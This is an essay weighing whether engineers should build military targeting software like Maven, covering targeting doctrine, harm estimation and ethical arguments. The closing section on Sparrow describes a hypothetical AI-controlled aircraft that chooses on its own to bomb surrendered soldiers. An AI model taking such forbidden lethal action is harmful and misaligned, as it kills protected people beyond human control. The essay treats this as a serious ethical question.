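# Whether engineers should build military targeting software or refuse: the case for staying inside defence firms

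## How a strike is planned and what targeting software changes

Targeting software is any program that helps a military find, select, check, approve or assign targets. It does not have to fire anything itself. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence feeds on a digital map and moves proposed targets through the approval process.

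Engineers disagree about whether anyone should build targeting software. Some argue that it makes strikes more accurate and better checked than the methods it replaces, so a conscientious engineer reduces harm by working on it. Others argue that some of this work is wrong even if it does good, or that the software doesn't deliver the promised benefit. Both sides rely on assumptions about how the software changes a strike, and it changes some steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

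### The targeting cycle and the manual methods

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual, divides it into six phases, which often overlap. A commander sets objectives. Staff develop and rank targets, then work out which weapons or other means would suit each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess what happened.

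The same manual separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff plan in advance against targets they already know exist, such as a headquarters building. Dynamic targeting deals with targets, such as a missile launcher on a road, that turn up or move during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The standards of evidence are supposed to be the same, though the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they strike it.

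Before Maven, analysts did this work with separate databases, spreadsheets, slides, chat and printed lists. These are the "manual methods" in the argument, although they always involved computers. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) describes the process without Maven as slow and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission. She reports that the corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that was celebrated for its efficiency and had drawn on more than 2,000. The comparison shows how much work a small staff can do, but not how often either group was wrong.

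### What the Maven Smart System is

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow job of using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to search drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recounts that the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted something larger. He wanted a battlefield map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it, and Palantir built that map.

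The software takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Manson gives a recent public count of 179 data feeds. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking in Klonick, Feldstein and Patja's *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (2026), doubts that anyone vets much of the raw intelligence beforehand. There is too much of it, and the hope is that software will separate the useful part from the noise.

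The user sees a map with layers they can switch on and off. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this display replaces eight or nine systems. In a demonstration transcribed in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, he turned a detection on the map into a proposed target with three mouse clicks. The proposal then moves to a screen for generating courses of action, which cover which unit should strike, with what, and from which direction. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they can see and do.

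### One building, from discovery to damage report

Suppose an enemy army stores missile parts in a warehouse on the edge of a town, and a clinic stands 150 metres away.

Analysts usually find such a building by studying a whole system, here the enemy's missile force. They break it into parts, such as launchers, fuel stores and supply roads, and ask which matter most and how fast the enemy could replace them. Done by hand, this takes long study of images and reports. Manson describes five people who watched drone surveillance on a screen all day and still missed a lot. Computer vision now does part of the watching. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes algorithms that mark launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images and publish the marks to the whole staff through Maven in real time. But a warehouse lacks a launcher's distinctive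 shape. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones tend to come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. The software therefore changes little about how analysts find this building.

Next, an analyst reads reports and compares images to judge what the building is for, and writes up that judgement. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies, but they recommend it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise. The commander can go ahead even if the agencies express doubt. Software can bring different kinds of evidence together and summarise documents, but it cannot supply facts that nobody collected.

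The analyst then records the result in an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages under a unique number that holds intelligence, planning and legal information. The military's central intelligence database also has an entry for each facility, with coordinates and a five-digit code for its function. The code matters because some later checks rely on it instead of examining the building. If the warehouse closed last year and a school moved in, the entry stays wrong until a person corrects it. A program that joins databases can show the old entry beside a recent photograph or business listing, which makes the contradiction easier to spot for anyone who looks.

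The no-strike list is a register of protected places that planners must check before a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how staff build it. They search the central database for certain function codes (43410 for hospitals, 49610 for ordinary schools), then add and verify entries from other sources, some of which arrive by phone, fax or personal visit. Staff compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes, and again before an attack. In 2015 they could already run the search with software and lay the result over a digital map, so this step was partly automatic before Maven. Probasco deliberately leaves out Maven's operational details, and she doesn't mention any automatic comparison with the list in her short description of the system. In the example, the clinic should be on the list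 but the warehouse should not.

Because the clinic is close, an analyst now estimates the harm to it. The official method has five levels and is simple enough to do on paper. A reference table gives each weapon a radius within which the risk to people or buildings exceeds a set threshold. The threshold at the first three levels is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. The analyst measures the radius outward from the target. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level, where the rules restrict the choice of weapon or fuse and the radius shrinks. Suppose the clinic is inside the radius at level 1, which is 300 metres, and at level 2, which is 180 metres, but outside it at level 3, where a particular weapon reduces it to 120 metres. The strike may then go ahead on the conditions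 set at level 3.

If the clinic had stayed inside the radius through level 4, the analyst would have estimated casualties at level 5. Under the 2015 rules, an estimate above a cut-off made the target sensitive, and sensitive targets could require approval from the defense secretary or the president. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, thinks such a cut-off is what forces commanders to discuss civilian casualties at all.

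Software can draw the circles and look up the tables faster, but the method works with or without it. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists paper-style worksheets and reference tables among the training materials, alongside a software tool. The estimate also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, and faster calculation does not fix this. Leaving out secondary explosions matters when the target is a store of missile parts.

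A board, advised by military lawyers, confirms that each target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders of the air, land and sea forces nominate targets for a given period, and the overall commander approves a ranked list or delegates that power. When this is done manually, offices pass requests and permissions to one another, while Maven carries the request through the chain of command on screen. Albergotti reports that human reviewers check a fixed target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and that if something seems odd, they would normally ask for a computer comparison of older and newer satellite images.

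Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, as a Council on Foreign Relations panel on the Iran war noted. However, Rozouvan (2026) writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, after conversations with the company, that once a person approves a target, the software can make the whole connection from sensor to weapon. The older handoffs between people were slow, but each gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

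Targeting software changes the strike itself less than any other step, at least when an aircrew is dropping a guided bomb on a building. It changes the planning just before the strike by recommending the unit, the munition and even the fuel. Afterwards, analysts study images to judge whether the attack worked and what else it damaged. Maven can store these assessments, and Klare writes that it can also review them and produce a new target list within minutes, so the next cycle can begin with very little pause.

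### Where language models fit

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were a late addition to Maven. In late 2024, Palantir began integrating Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model. Mathews (2026) describes Palantir as the main channel through which the Pentagon has used Claude. NDTV, citing a Wired report, describes a Palantir demonstration in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst then asks a chatbot about the activity and can use the same chat to generate possible battlefield plans.

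Accounts differ on how close this comes to choosing targets. Manson says that the language models speed up the processes that lead to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision. Klare goes further, saying that users of the combined system can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The two accounts are compatible, because sorting known sites is a different task from detecting new ones. Still, the ranking affects what a busy officer looks at first, so even one who approves every strike in person may be choosing from a list that a model ranked.

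### Mistaken strikes, incidental harm and the law

A strike on the warehouse can kill or injure civilians in two ways. In a mistaken strike, the attacker wrongly believes that a person or place is a military target. For example, the missile parts were moved out months ago and families now shelter inside. Incidental civilian harm is death, injury or damage that the attacker foresees and accepts when attacking a real military target. For example, the parts are still there, but the blast also injures patients at the clinic. The official phrase "collateral damage" can blur the two, since the Joint Chiefs define it as "unintentional or incidental" harm.

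The difference matters for judging software because different steps guard against each kind of harm. To estimate harm, an analyst measures the danger to whatever surrounds the target, assuming the target itself has been identified correctly. The analyst can do this perfectly even when the target is a building full of civilians that was mistaken for a military one. Better identification doesn't protect the clinic if the commander knows about the patients and accepts the risk to them.

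Three legal duties apply to any strike. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Protection depends on use, so a school where soldiers store weapons can become a lawful target. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is practicable to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the expected harm would not be excessive.

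Governments disagree on some details of how the duties relate. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) puts distinction and "all feasible precautions" in the same paragraph, but the United States entered a reservation, arguing that the obligation to minimise incidental harm derives from proportionality, not distinction. On either reading, legality depends on what people could reasonably have known. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions by the information "reasonably available at the time". A mistaken strike is therefore not always unlawful, and neither is an attack that kills many bystanders. Software that makes a relevant fact easy to find also makes it harder to argue that checking was not feasible.

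### Four kinds of engineering job

Jobs in targeting software involve different steps in this process. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop Maven under a lead contractor, ECS Federal, which brought firms in and out in 90-day cycles. The companies' work falls roughly into four kinds.

Engineers train object-recognition algorithms to find launchers or vehicles in images. They label pictures, test the results and retrain the algorithms when the terrain or weather changes. Several vendors have competed to supply these algorithms for Maven, and soldiers have switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The errors that matter here are false identifications, so this work mainly affects the risk of mistaken strikes.

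Joining databases means connecting feeds and records so that a user can see everything known about a place at once. Using a language model to summarise documents falls in the same category. Engineers who do this work well can expose an outdated entry, but if they are careless they can spread it to every screen in the headquarters, where it looks as reliable as the rest of the data.

Engineers who build the approval workflow design the steps between a dot on the map and an order, including the target boards, the recommended weapons and the buttons. Palantir became the main supplier of this part. The workflow most directly affects speed, and therefore how many targets a staff can process and how long each reviewer spends on one. An engineer can also build in a mandatory pause, for instance by making the software hold a request until a lawyer has signed it.

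Engineers who build checks and warnings test the algorithms, as the MORSE Corporation did for Maven, or make tools that could stop a strike or warn against it. Such a tool might flag a target near a protected site, or enforce the existing rule that images used to estimate harm should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. This is the work that most plainly serves the duty of precaution, provided that users cannot simply click past the warnings.

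The four kinds of work overlap in practice. Palantir's field engineers trained soldiers, collected complaints and went on deployments, which could involve all four in a week. Even so, an argument that justifies building a no-strike warning may not justify a faster approval button.

### The position in late 2026

The United States used Maven throughout the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports Stanley's figures of 13,000 targets in 38 days and 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used by the military each day. In March the deputy defense secretary set out in a memo to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every regional command already used it. By May the government had barred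 Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and other firms in its place. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Two Google DeepMind researchers left in October, and one had been on leave since Google signed.

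## The argument for staying, set out step by step

### Qureshi's two bets

In *Reflections on Palantir* (2024), Nabeel Qureshi explains why he spent eight years at the company as an engineer working closely with customers. He sorts its work into three categories. Ordinary corporate projects, such as software for FedEx, are morally neutral. Some work is clearly good, such as helping the US public health agency respond to a pandemic. The rest is a grey area because it serves institutions that do both good and harm, so the right choice depends on the case. He puts the military in this category, along with spy agencies, the police, immigration enforcement, oil companies and health insurers.

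Qureshi understood Palantir's critics to think that nobody should work in grey areas, because doing so sometimes means taking part in bad decisions. He calls this view "an abdication of responsibility". He argues that a country needs soldiers and police, and that even people who dislike some policing call the police when someone robs their house. If conscientious engineers all stay away, those institutions have to fix their problems without them.

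This is a good reason for somebody to do the work, but it doesn't show that any particular engineer should, or that every job in the institution is acceptable. An engineer who would build a no-strike warning but not a faster approval button hasn't rejected military work altogether.

Qureshi doesn't think there is a general answer. In his view, staying means betting that the institution does more good than bad and that "being in the room is better than not". He writes that these bets were good enough for him, and that other people went elsewhere. He also warns that the same reasoning could justify doing whatever those in power want.

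His evidence for the first bet is that Palantir's software helped to stop several terrorist attacks, which he thinks is enough to vindicate the company. He can't give details, so readers can't check this, and he doesn't weigh any harm against it. For the second bet, he points to the freedom engineers had. Almost everyone had the same job title, and colleagues admired people who ignored a director and built what they thought was right. One entry-level engineer argued with a director while about a thousand people were copied in. But being free to decide what to build doesn't give engineers a say in how an army uses it.

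Qureshi spent most of his time at Palantir on health and biology, and he discloses that he held shares in the company when he wrote the essay. The essay is useful for the structure of its argument, but it offers no data on targeting accuracy, so evidence about strikes has to come from elsewhere.

### Machines, soldiers and the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an older, more technical argument that would support the first bet if it held for targeting software. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He was writing about armed robots that choose and attack targets themselves, which goes well beyond targeting software.

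Arkin gave six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure what it is looking at. Its sensors may pick up more than a person's eyes and ears. It has no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine more information than a person can, and do so faster. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations.

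For the human side of the comparison, he drew on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

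These findings matter less for targeting software, because an analyst judging a warehouse from satellite images isn't afraid for her life. Arkin's points about scenario fulfilment and combining information apply best, because staff at a headquarters can still see what they expect to see and have more data than they can read.

In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo (2026) makes the case for analysts directly. Writing two weeks after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, he blames civilian casualties largely on misidentification, outdated intelligence and overloaded staff. He proposes that a language model compare each target's database entry with recent images and news reports, and send any contradiction to a person before the strike.

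Van Roo guesses that language models improve targeting accuracy by 5 to 8 per cent. If 3 to 5 per cent of targeting decisions now lead to an incident with civilian casualties, this improvement would prevent roughly two to four incidents per thousand decisions. He admits the estimate is rough and that nobody is collecting the data to test it. He also says nobody had built the checking tool he describes, so his argument supports building one more than it supports the software in use at the time.

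Arkin was cautious about his own proposal too. One of the "daunting problems" he listed was getting a machine to tell combatants from civilians. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written around 2013 and partly funded by the US Army Research Office, reported only a prototype tested in simulation. He thought robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and that if they ever did, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them. He supported a moratorium until such systems met international standards.

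Sean Welsh, in a 2015 article for The Conversation, turned this kind of reasoning into advice for AI researchers. More than 2,400 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Welsh refused to sign. He took the objections to these weapons seriously. A robot might not be able to tell a civilian from a fighter, for example, or to judge whether a target is worth the risk to bystanders. But he thought AI researchers were best placed to work on these problems. He argued that they should study which of a soldier's functions a machine could take over, so that governments could set policy using experimental data.

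Welsh asked for research that might show the machine doesn't work. An engineer at a defence firm has a product to deliver and may find it much harder to report that result.

### The duty to defend

Some of Palantir's leaders have argued for defence work without claiming that it reduces civilian deaths. Joe Lonsdale, who helped found the company and later invested in other defence firms, starts from the claim that the United States sometimes has to fight evil. He writes in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists* (2023) that the country needs superior technology to defend itself, and that this "obligates technologists to participate".

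Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, adds an argument about fairness, which in effect accuses engineers who refuse military work of free riding. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), he complains that many engineers will optimise advertisements but won't write software for the Marines, although the country's protection made their fortunes possible. He also says that America's adversaries will go ahead with AI weapons in the meantime. In *Silicon Valley should take up arms* (2025), a book extract published by Semafor, Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska describe engineers who enjoy American security but bear none of the burden of providing it.

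In April 2026, Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of Karp and Zamiska's book. In it, Karp and Zamiska say that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". The summary drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*.

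This duty would apply even if the software made no strike more accurate, so evidence about mistakes can't refute it or do much to support it. But if engineers owe their country something for its protection, they might meet that obligation by paying taxes or working on cyber defence, and it isn't obvious why they should have to build targeting software.

The duty also depends on what the military is doing. Karp and Zamiska want the country to keep debating its wars while still building the better rifle or software that a Marine asks for. Other defenders of military technology require that the war be just. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) recounts that the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones on this condition in 2010. An engineer who thinks a particular war is mere aggression can accept a duty of national defence but deny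 that it covers that war.

Lonsdale also acknowledges that anyone with money in defence companies, himself included, has at least a slight incentive to favour confrontation. He thinks the public and its elected representatives should decide questions of war and peace, and that technologists shouldn't push the country towards war.

More recently, Palantir has moved towards the harm-reduction argument. In November 2026, Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* described a new focus on civilian protection and linked it to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

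### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the harm-reduction case in full. It needs five premises:

1. The strikes will happen anyway.
2. The software lowers the number of mistakes per strike.
3. Total harm therefore falls.
4. This engineer's presence makes a difference.
5. No constraint forbids the work.

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would have better results than the alternatives.

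The argument works only if about the same number of strikes would happen with or without the targeting software. Premise 1 is easy to confuse with more general claims about inevitability. Arkin thinks that war will continue. Carlson (2023), writing as chief lawyer of the drone-software company Shield AI, says in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* that militaries will inevitably use autonomous systems as weapons. Both could be right even if the number of strikes depended on how good the targeting software was.

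Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more mistaken strikes if it increases the total number of strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes a month with manual methods and 40 are mistaken. Software that halves the error rate cuts the mistakes to 20 if the number of strikes stays the same. If the software also allows the air force to carry out 2,500 strikes, there will be 50 mistakes. Premise 3 also requires that incidental civilian harm doesn't rise by enough to cancel the gain from fewer mistakes.

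Defenders of premise 2 usually claim that better software gives people more control. Carlson imagines a weapon that aborts its strike unless it confirms that an enemy vehicle is at the target location. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", because anyone involved in killing people should be minimising collateral damage.

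Luckey also gives an argument for premise 4. According to UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and future war* (2022), he told an audience that refusing to work on autonomous weapons leaves the work to "less principled people". This argument assumes that the replacement would be worse, and that an individual's principles change what the company builds.

Premises 1 and 4 are in some tension. If the strikes will happen anyway because the military can always find another supplier or programmer, it can presumably replace this engineer too. The premises are consistent if the number of strikes is fixed but the quality of the software isn't. An engineer who relies on both should be able to name a feature that would be worse or missing without her.

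### What the premises support

Staying is allowed if premise 5 is true and the work doesn't make things worse. People may take ordinary jobs that do no special good, so an engineer who claims only that staying is allowed doesn't have to prove that her software saves lives or that her own presence makes a difference. But she does have to justify staying if the work increases total harm, because a constraint might forbid helping to cause more civilian deaths.

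To show that staying is better than leaving, an engineer needs the other premises too. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to establish premise 3, which is a claim about the software. Premise 4 connects the benefit described in premise 3 to her. She also has to compare that benefit with the good she would do in a different job. If premise 5 is false, the first four show only that a forbidden act has good results.

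Showing that staying is required is harder still. It takes all five premises and another one, for example that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. The engineer must also be unable to prevent as much harm elsewhere. Arkin's "moral imperative" doesn't go this far, because it concerns whether armies should use a machine, not whether any given person should build it. The duty to defend one's country can make staying required without premises 2 and 3, but the argument still needs premise 5, since that duty doesn't oblige anyone to do what is forbidden.

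Qureshi mostly claims that staying is allowed. His phrase about abdicating responsibility suggests something closer to a requirement, but his argument doesn't establish one.

### Which premise each critic denies

Critics of premise 1 think the technology affects whether wars and strikes happen. Welsh lists the objection that robots will make wars easier to start and therefore more frequent. The open letter he refused to sign also treats the arms race as avoidable, since it predicts one only if a major military power pushes ahead.

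Witnesses challenged premise 2 in 2023, when a House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapons. They warned against confusing the benefits of military AI with better compliance with the laws of war (Computer Weekly, *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session*). At a later session, legal experts and software engineers went further, saying that AI can't make sense of the complicated context of combat (Computer Weekly, *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*). In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller treat the issue as a comparison with human soldiers, so showing a machine's limits doesn't settle it.

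The objection to premise 3 is about volume and speed. Brian Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon is shortening the path from data to strike without a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Van Roo, who supports the technology, accepts that greater precision could lead politicians to authorise more strikes and that the total toll could rise. He wants someone to measure both the toll per strike and the total.

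People who deny premise 4 think that the engineer is replaceable, or that she has too little influence to matter. They can cite Project Maven. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, Palantir took on the work. But the example also counts against refusing, because if one company's refusal changed so little, one engineer's may change even less.

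Critics of premise 5 can accept every prediction in the other four. Google employees wrote that building technology to assist military surveillance, with "potentially lethal outcomes", was "not acceptable", and their objection didn't depend on error rates. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) finds that the theoretical basis for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban on developing and deploying them.

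In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) disputes objections that rest on the machine not being human. One is the claim that a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. A 2025 commentary, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, responds to him. These arguments concern weapons that act on their own. A critic who applies them to targeting software, where a person still approves the strike, has to explain what is wrong with helping that person decide.

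## Deciding whether any weapons work is ruled out in principle

An engineer can examine premise 5 before looking at any accuracy figures, because if a constraint forbids the work, she can skip the harder factual questions. The most general objections are to the work itself. They would hold even in a just war, and even for an engineer who has no qualms and so would not lose what Bernard Williams called her integrity.

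### Designs outlast the wars that prompted them

The philosopher John Forge, in *Designed to Kill* (2012), argues that taking part in weapons research is wrong because its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm people, and that every attempt to justify it fails. He restated the argument in *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019). Leveringhaus, who reviewed both books, notes that the argument covers inventors who worked before modern science as well as today's engineers. Forge objects to designing new weapons, but his argument doesn't depend on pacifism, since he accepts that some wars are just and that a country may manufacture weapons to fight them.

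Forge starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people without justification. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), he adds a "means principle" that it is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. In a later exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he says that harm can be justified only by preventing at least as much harm as one causes.

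The rest of the argument concerns the plans a weapons designer produces. They outlast any weapon built from them, and anyone with the materials and skill can reuse them. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult already centuries old at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE. The designer therefore can't know who will use her work or for what, and Forge concludes that she can never have good reason to think its uses will be justified. His main example is Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Szilard and others asked the American government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island, but the government dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

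This argument covers targeting software, because Forge counts the command and communications software needed to use weapons as part of weapons research. He also answers the claim that precision spares civilians. Suppose a bridge stands near a hospital. An attacker who wants to hit the bridge and spare the hospital will prefer a guided bomb, but so will an attacker who wants to hit the hospital. Precision helps both, so Forge's objection stands even if premise 2 is true.

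Galliott replies that the argument would also rule out designing cars, which kill people, yet society regulates their design without forbidding it. Forge answers that designers are always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what they designed it to do. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer isn't to blame, because trucks are for hauling goods. He says weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

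Forge doesn't blame designers for every death either. He thinks a designer is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe her weapon would be used in the conflict where they happened. German killing squads murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union with a rifle that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898, and Forge doesn't hold Mauser responsible. Software engineers are harder to excuse on this test because they go on changing their product while customers use it, and someone who updated Maven in March 2026 knew which war the update was for.

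The last step in Forge's argument is the weakest. He first says a designer needs good reason to believe her work will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, which is a comparison of totals. He then faults her because she can't be sure it will have *only* justified uses, which is a much higher standard. She might expect some misuse and still think the weapon will save far more people than it kills. Forge could reply that nobody can estimate such totals over decades. But the good uses are just as hard to predict as the bad ones, so this uncertainty counts against the designer only if she bears the burden of proof.

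Forge does place it on her. In his view, people are to blame for providing the means to harm, but not for failing to prevent harm. Galliott holds almost the opposite: the more skill and resources people have, the more they are obliged to act, so the firms best able to build safer weapons should do so. This is their central disagreement. An engineer who accepts Forge's distinction should refuse and needs no data to decide, but one who doesn't will want to know how much harm the work would cause and prevent in total.

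### A country under invasion

Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 is a hard test for Forge. If any weapons work is justified, so is the work of an engineer in Kyiv who writes software to find Russian artillery in drone footage.

In a similar case, Forge calls it "altogether justified" that Soviet factories built T-34 and KV tanks to fight the German invasion. He does not extend that justification to designing the tanks, because the Soviet Union later used T-34s to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. By the same reasoning, Ukrainians may manufacture shells and install existing targeting software, but the engineer in Kyiv may not write a new program.

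This is hard to accept. The factories could build T-34s only because someone had designed them, so Forge approves of a defence that relied on work he condemns. Even if he said that the designers did wrong and the factory workers put the result to good use, a country that took his advice would have to fight with old weapons, or with weapons from less scrupulous designers, against an invader under no such restriction. He tells Galliott that if everyone agreed to a ban there would be no such weapons, which doesn't help a country whose enemy hasn't agreed.

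Forge's earlier work was less strict. In *The Morality of weapons research*, an article that preceded the books, he described his account as "not, however, absolutist". In 2007 he suggested that young scientists should never do weapons research in peacetime, but could do it when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression. They would keep the patent, license it to the state until the threat had passed, and have any remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might sound utopian. By 2021 he had dropped the exception and concluded that a moral person doesn't do weapons research at all.

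The 2007 proposal is more workable for software than for rifles. At least ten countries have manufactured Kalashnikovs, and no licence could recall those rifles. A system like Maven depends on data feeds, user accounts and algorithms that someone must retrain when the terrain changes, and the supplier can withdraw all of these. But the company and its customer hold that control, and an engineer may have no say in how they use it. A stolen or copied detection algorithm would also keep working for a while. Still, the engineer in Kyiv can reduce the risk that worries Forge by training her software for one front and one enemy's equipment, under a licence that expires. The Ukrainian case suggests that his point about later use is a good reason to limit what one builds, but not a good enough reason to refuse to build anything.

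### Software that can only stop a strike

Galliott asks why a missile's seeker couldn't recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike that a commander had ordered, or why designers couldn't program the locations of schools and hospitals into a weapon to constrain it. An engineer who agrees with Forge about weapons might still want to build such safeguards.

Forge's own idea of primary purpose seems to allow work on a program that flags a target near a clinic, or holds a request until a lawyer has signed it, because the program is designed to prevent an attack. Nobody can kill anyone with such a program, so the means principle doesn't obviously apply.

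But it can be hard to separate a check from the weapon it belongs to. If an army won't buy a new targeting system until it has a no-strike warning, the engineer who supplies the warning has helped put the whole system into service. Forge's point about the guided bomb also applies to the data. Planners can use a register of hospital coordinates to avoid hospitals, but an attacker could use it to find and hit them.

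A fair test is whether the component would help anyone carry out an attack that they couldn't or wouldn't carry out without it. A warning added to a system that an army already uses clearly wouldn't. A seeker that makes a new missile acceptable to its buyers probably would, even if the seeker only ever aborts strikes. On this reading, Forge's argument applies to some engineers who build checks, but not all of them.

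### Pacifism

Unlike Forge, pacifists deny that any war is justified. Absolute pacifists think that killing people in war is always wrong, even in defence. Contingent pacifists think that a just war is possible in theory, but that real wars kill too many innocent people to qualify.

The best-known reply is that force can be justified to defend other people. According to Richard Marshall's interview for the philosophy site 3:16 AM, it goes back to Augustine, who argued against the pacifism that had been orthodox among early Christians. He thought Christians could fight to protect the innocent from unjust aggression once every other remedy had failed. Turning the other cheek is admirable in a victim, but less so in a bystander who could have helped. An absolute pacifist has to accept leaving innocent people undefended when only force could protect them, while a contingent pacifist can agree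 with Augustine and still say that actual wars don't meet his conditions.

Absolute pacifism forbids building detection algorithms, targeting databases and approval workflows, however accurate they are. Contingent pacifism forbids them too, but its case depends partly on facts, so software that greatly reduced the number of innocent people killed would weaken it. Pacifists can disagree about building checks and warnings, much as conscientious objectors disagreed about serving as army medics. Some wanted to save lives wherever they could, while others thought any service supported the war.

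### Letting a machine choose whom to kill

People with a narrower objection accept war and most weapons but not machines that select human targets. Sharkey (2018) quotes the US Defense Department's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. Maven doesn't fit this definition as long as a person approves each strike, but some versions of the objection still apply to it.

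One objection in principle is that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that a war can't be just unless somebody can answer for the people killed in it, since otherwise the attacker treats the enemy "like vermin". He thinks nobody can answer for this attack. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict the choices of a machine that learns. The commander who sent it into battle didn't control those choices either. The machine can't be held responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow compares it to a child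 soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to take the blame.

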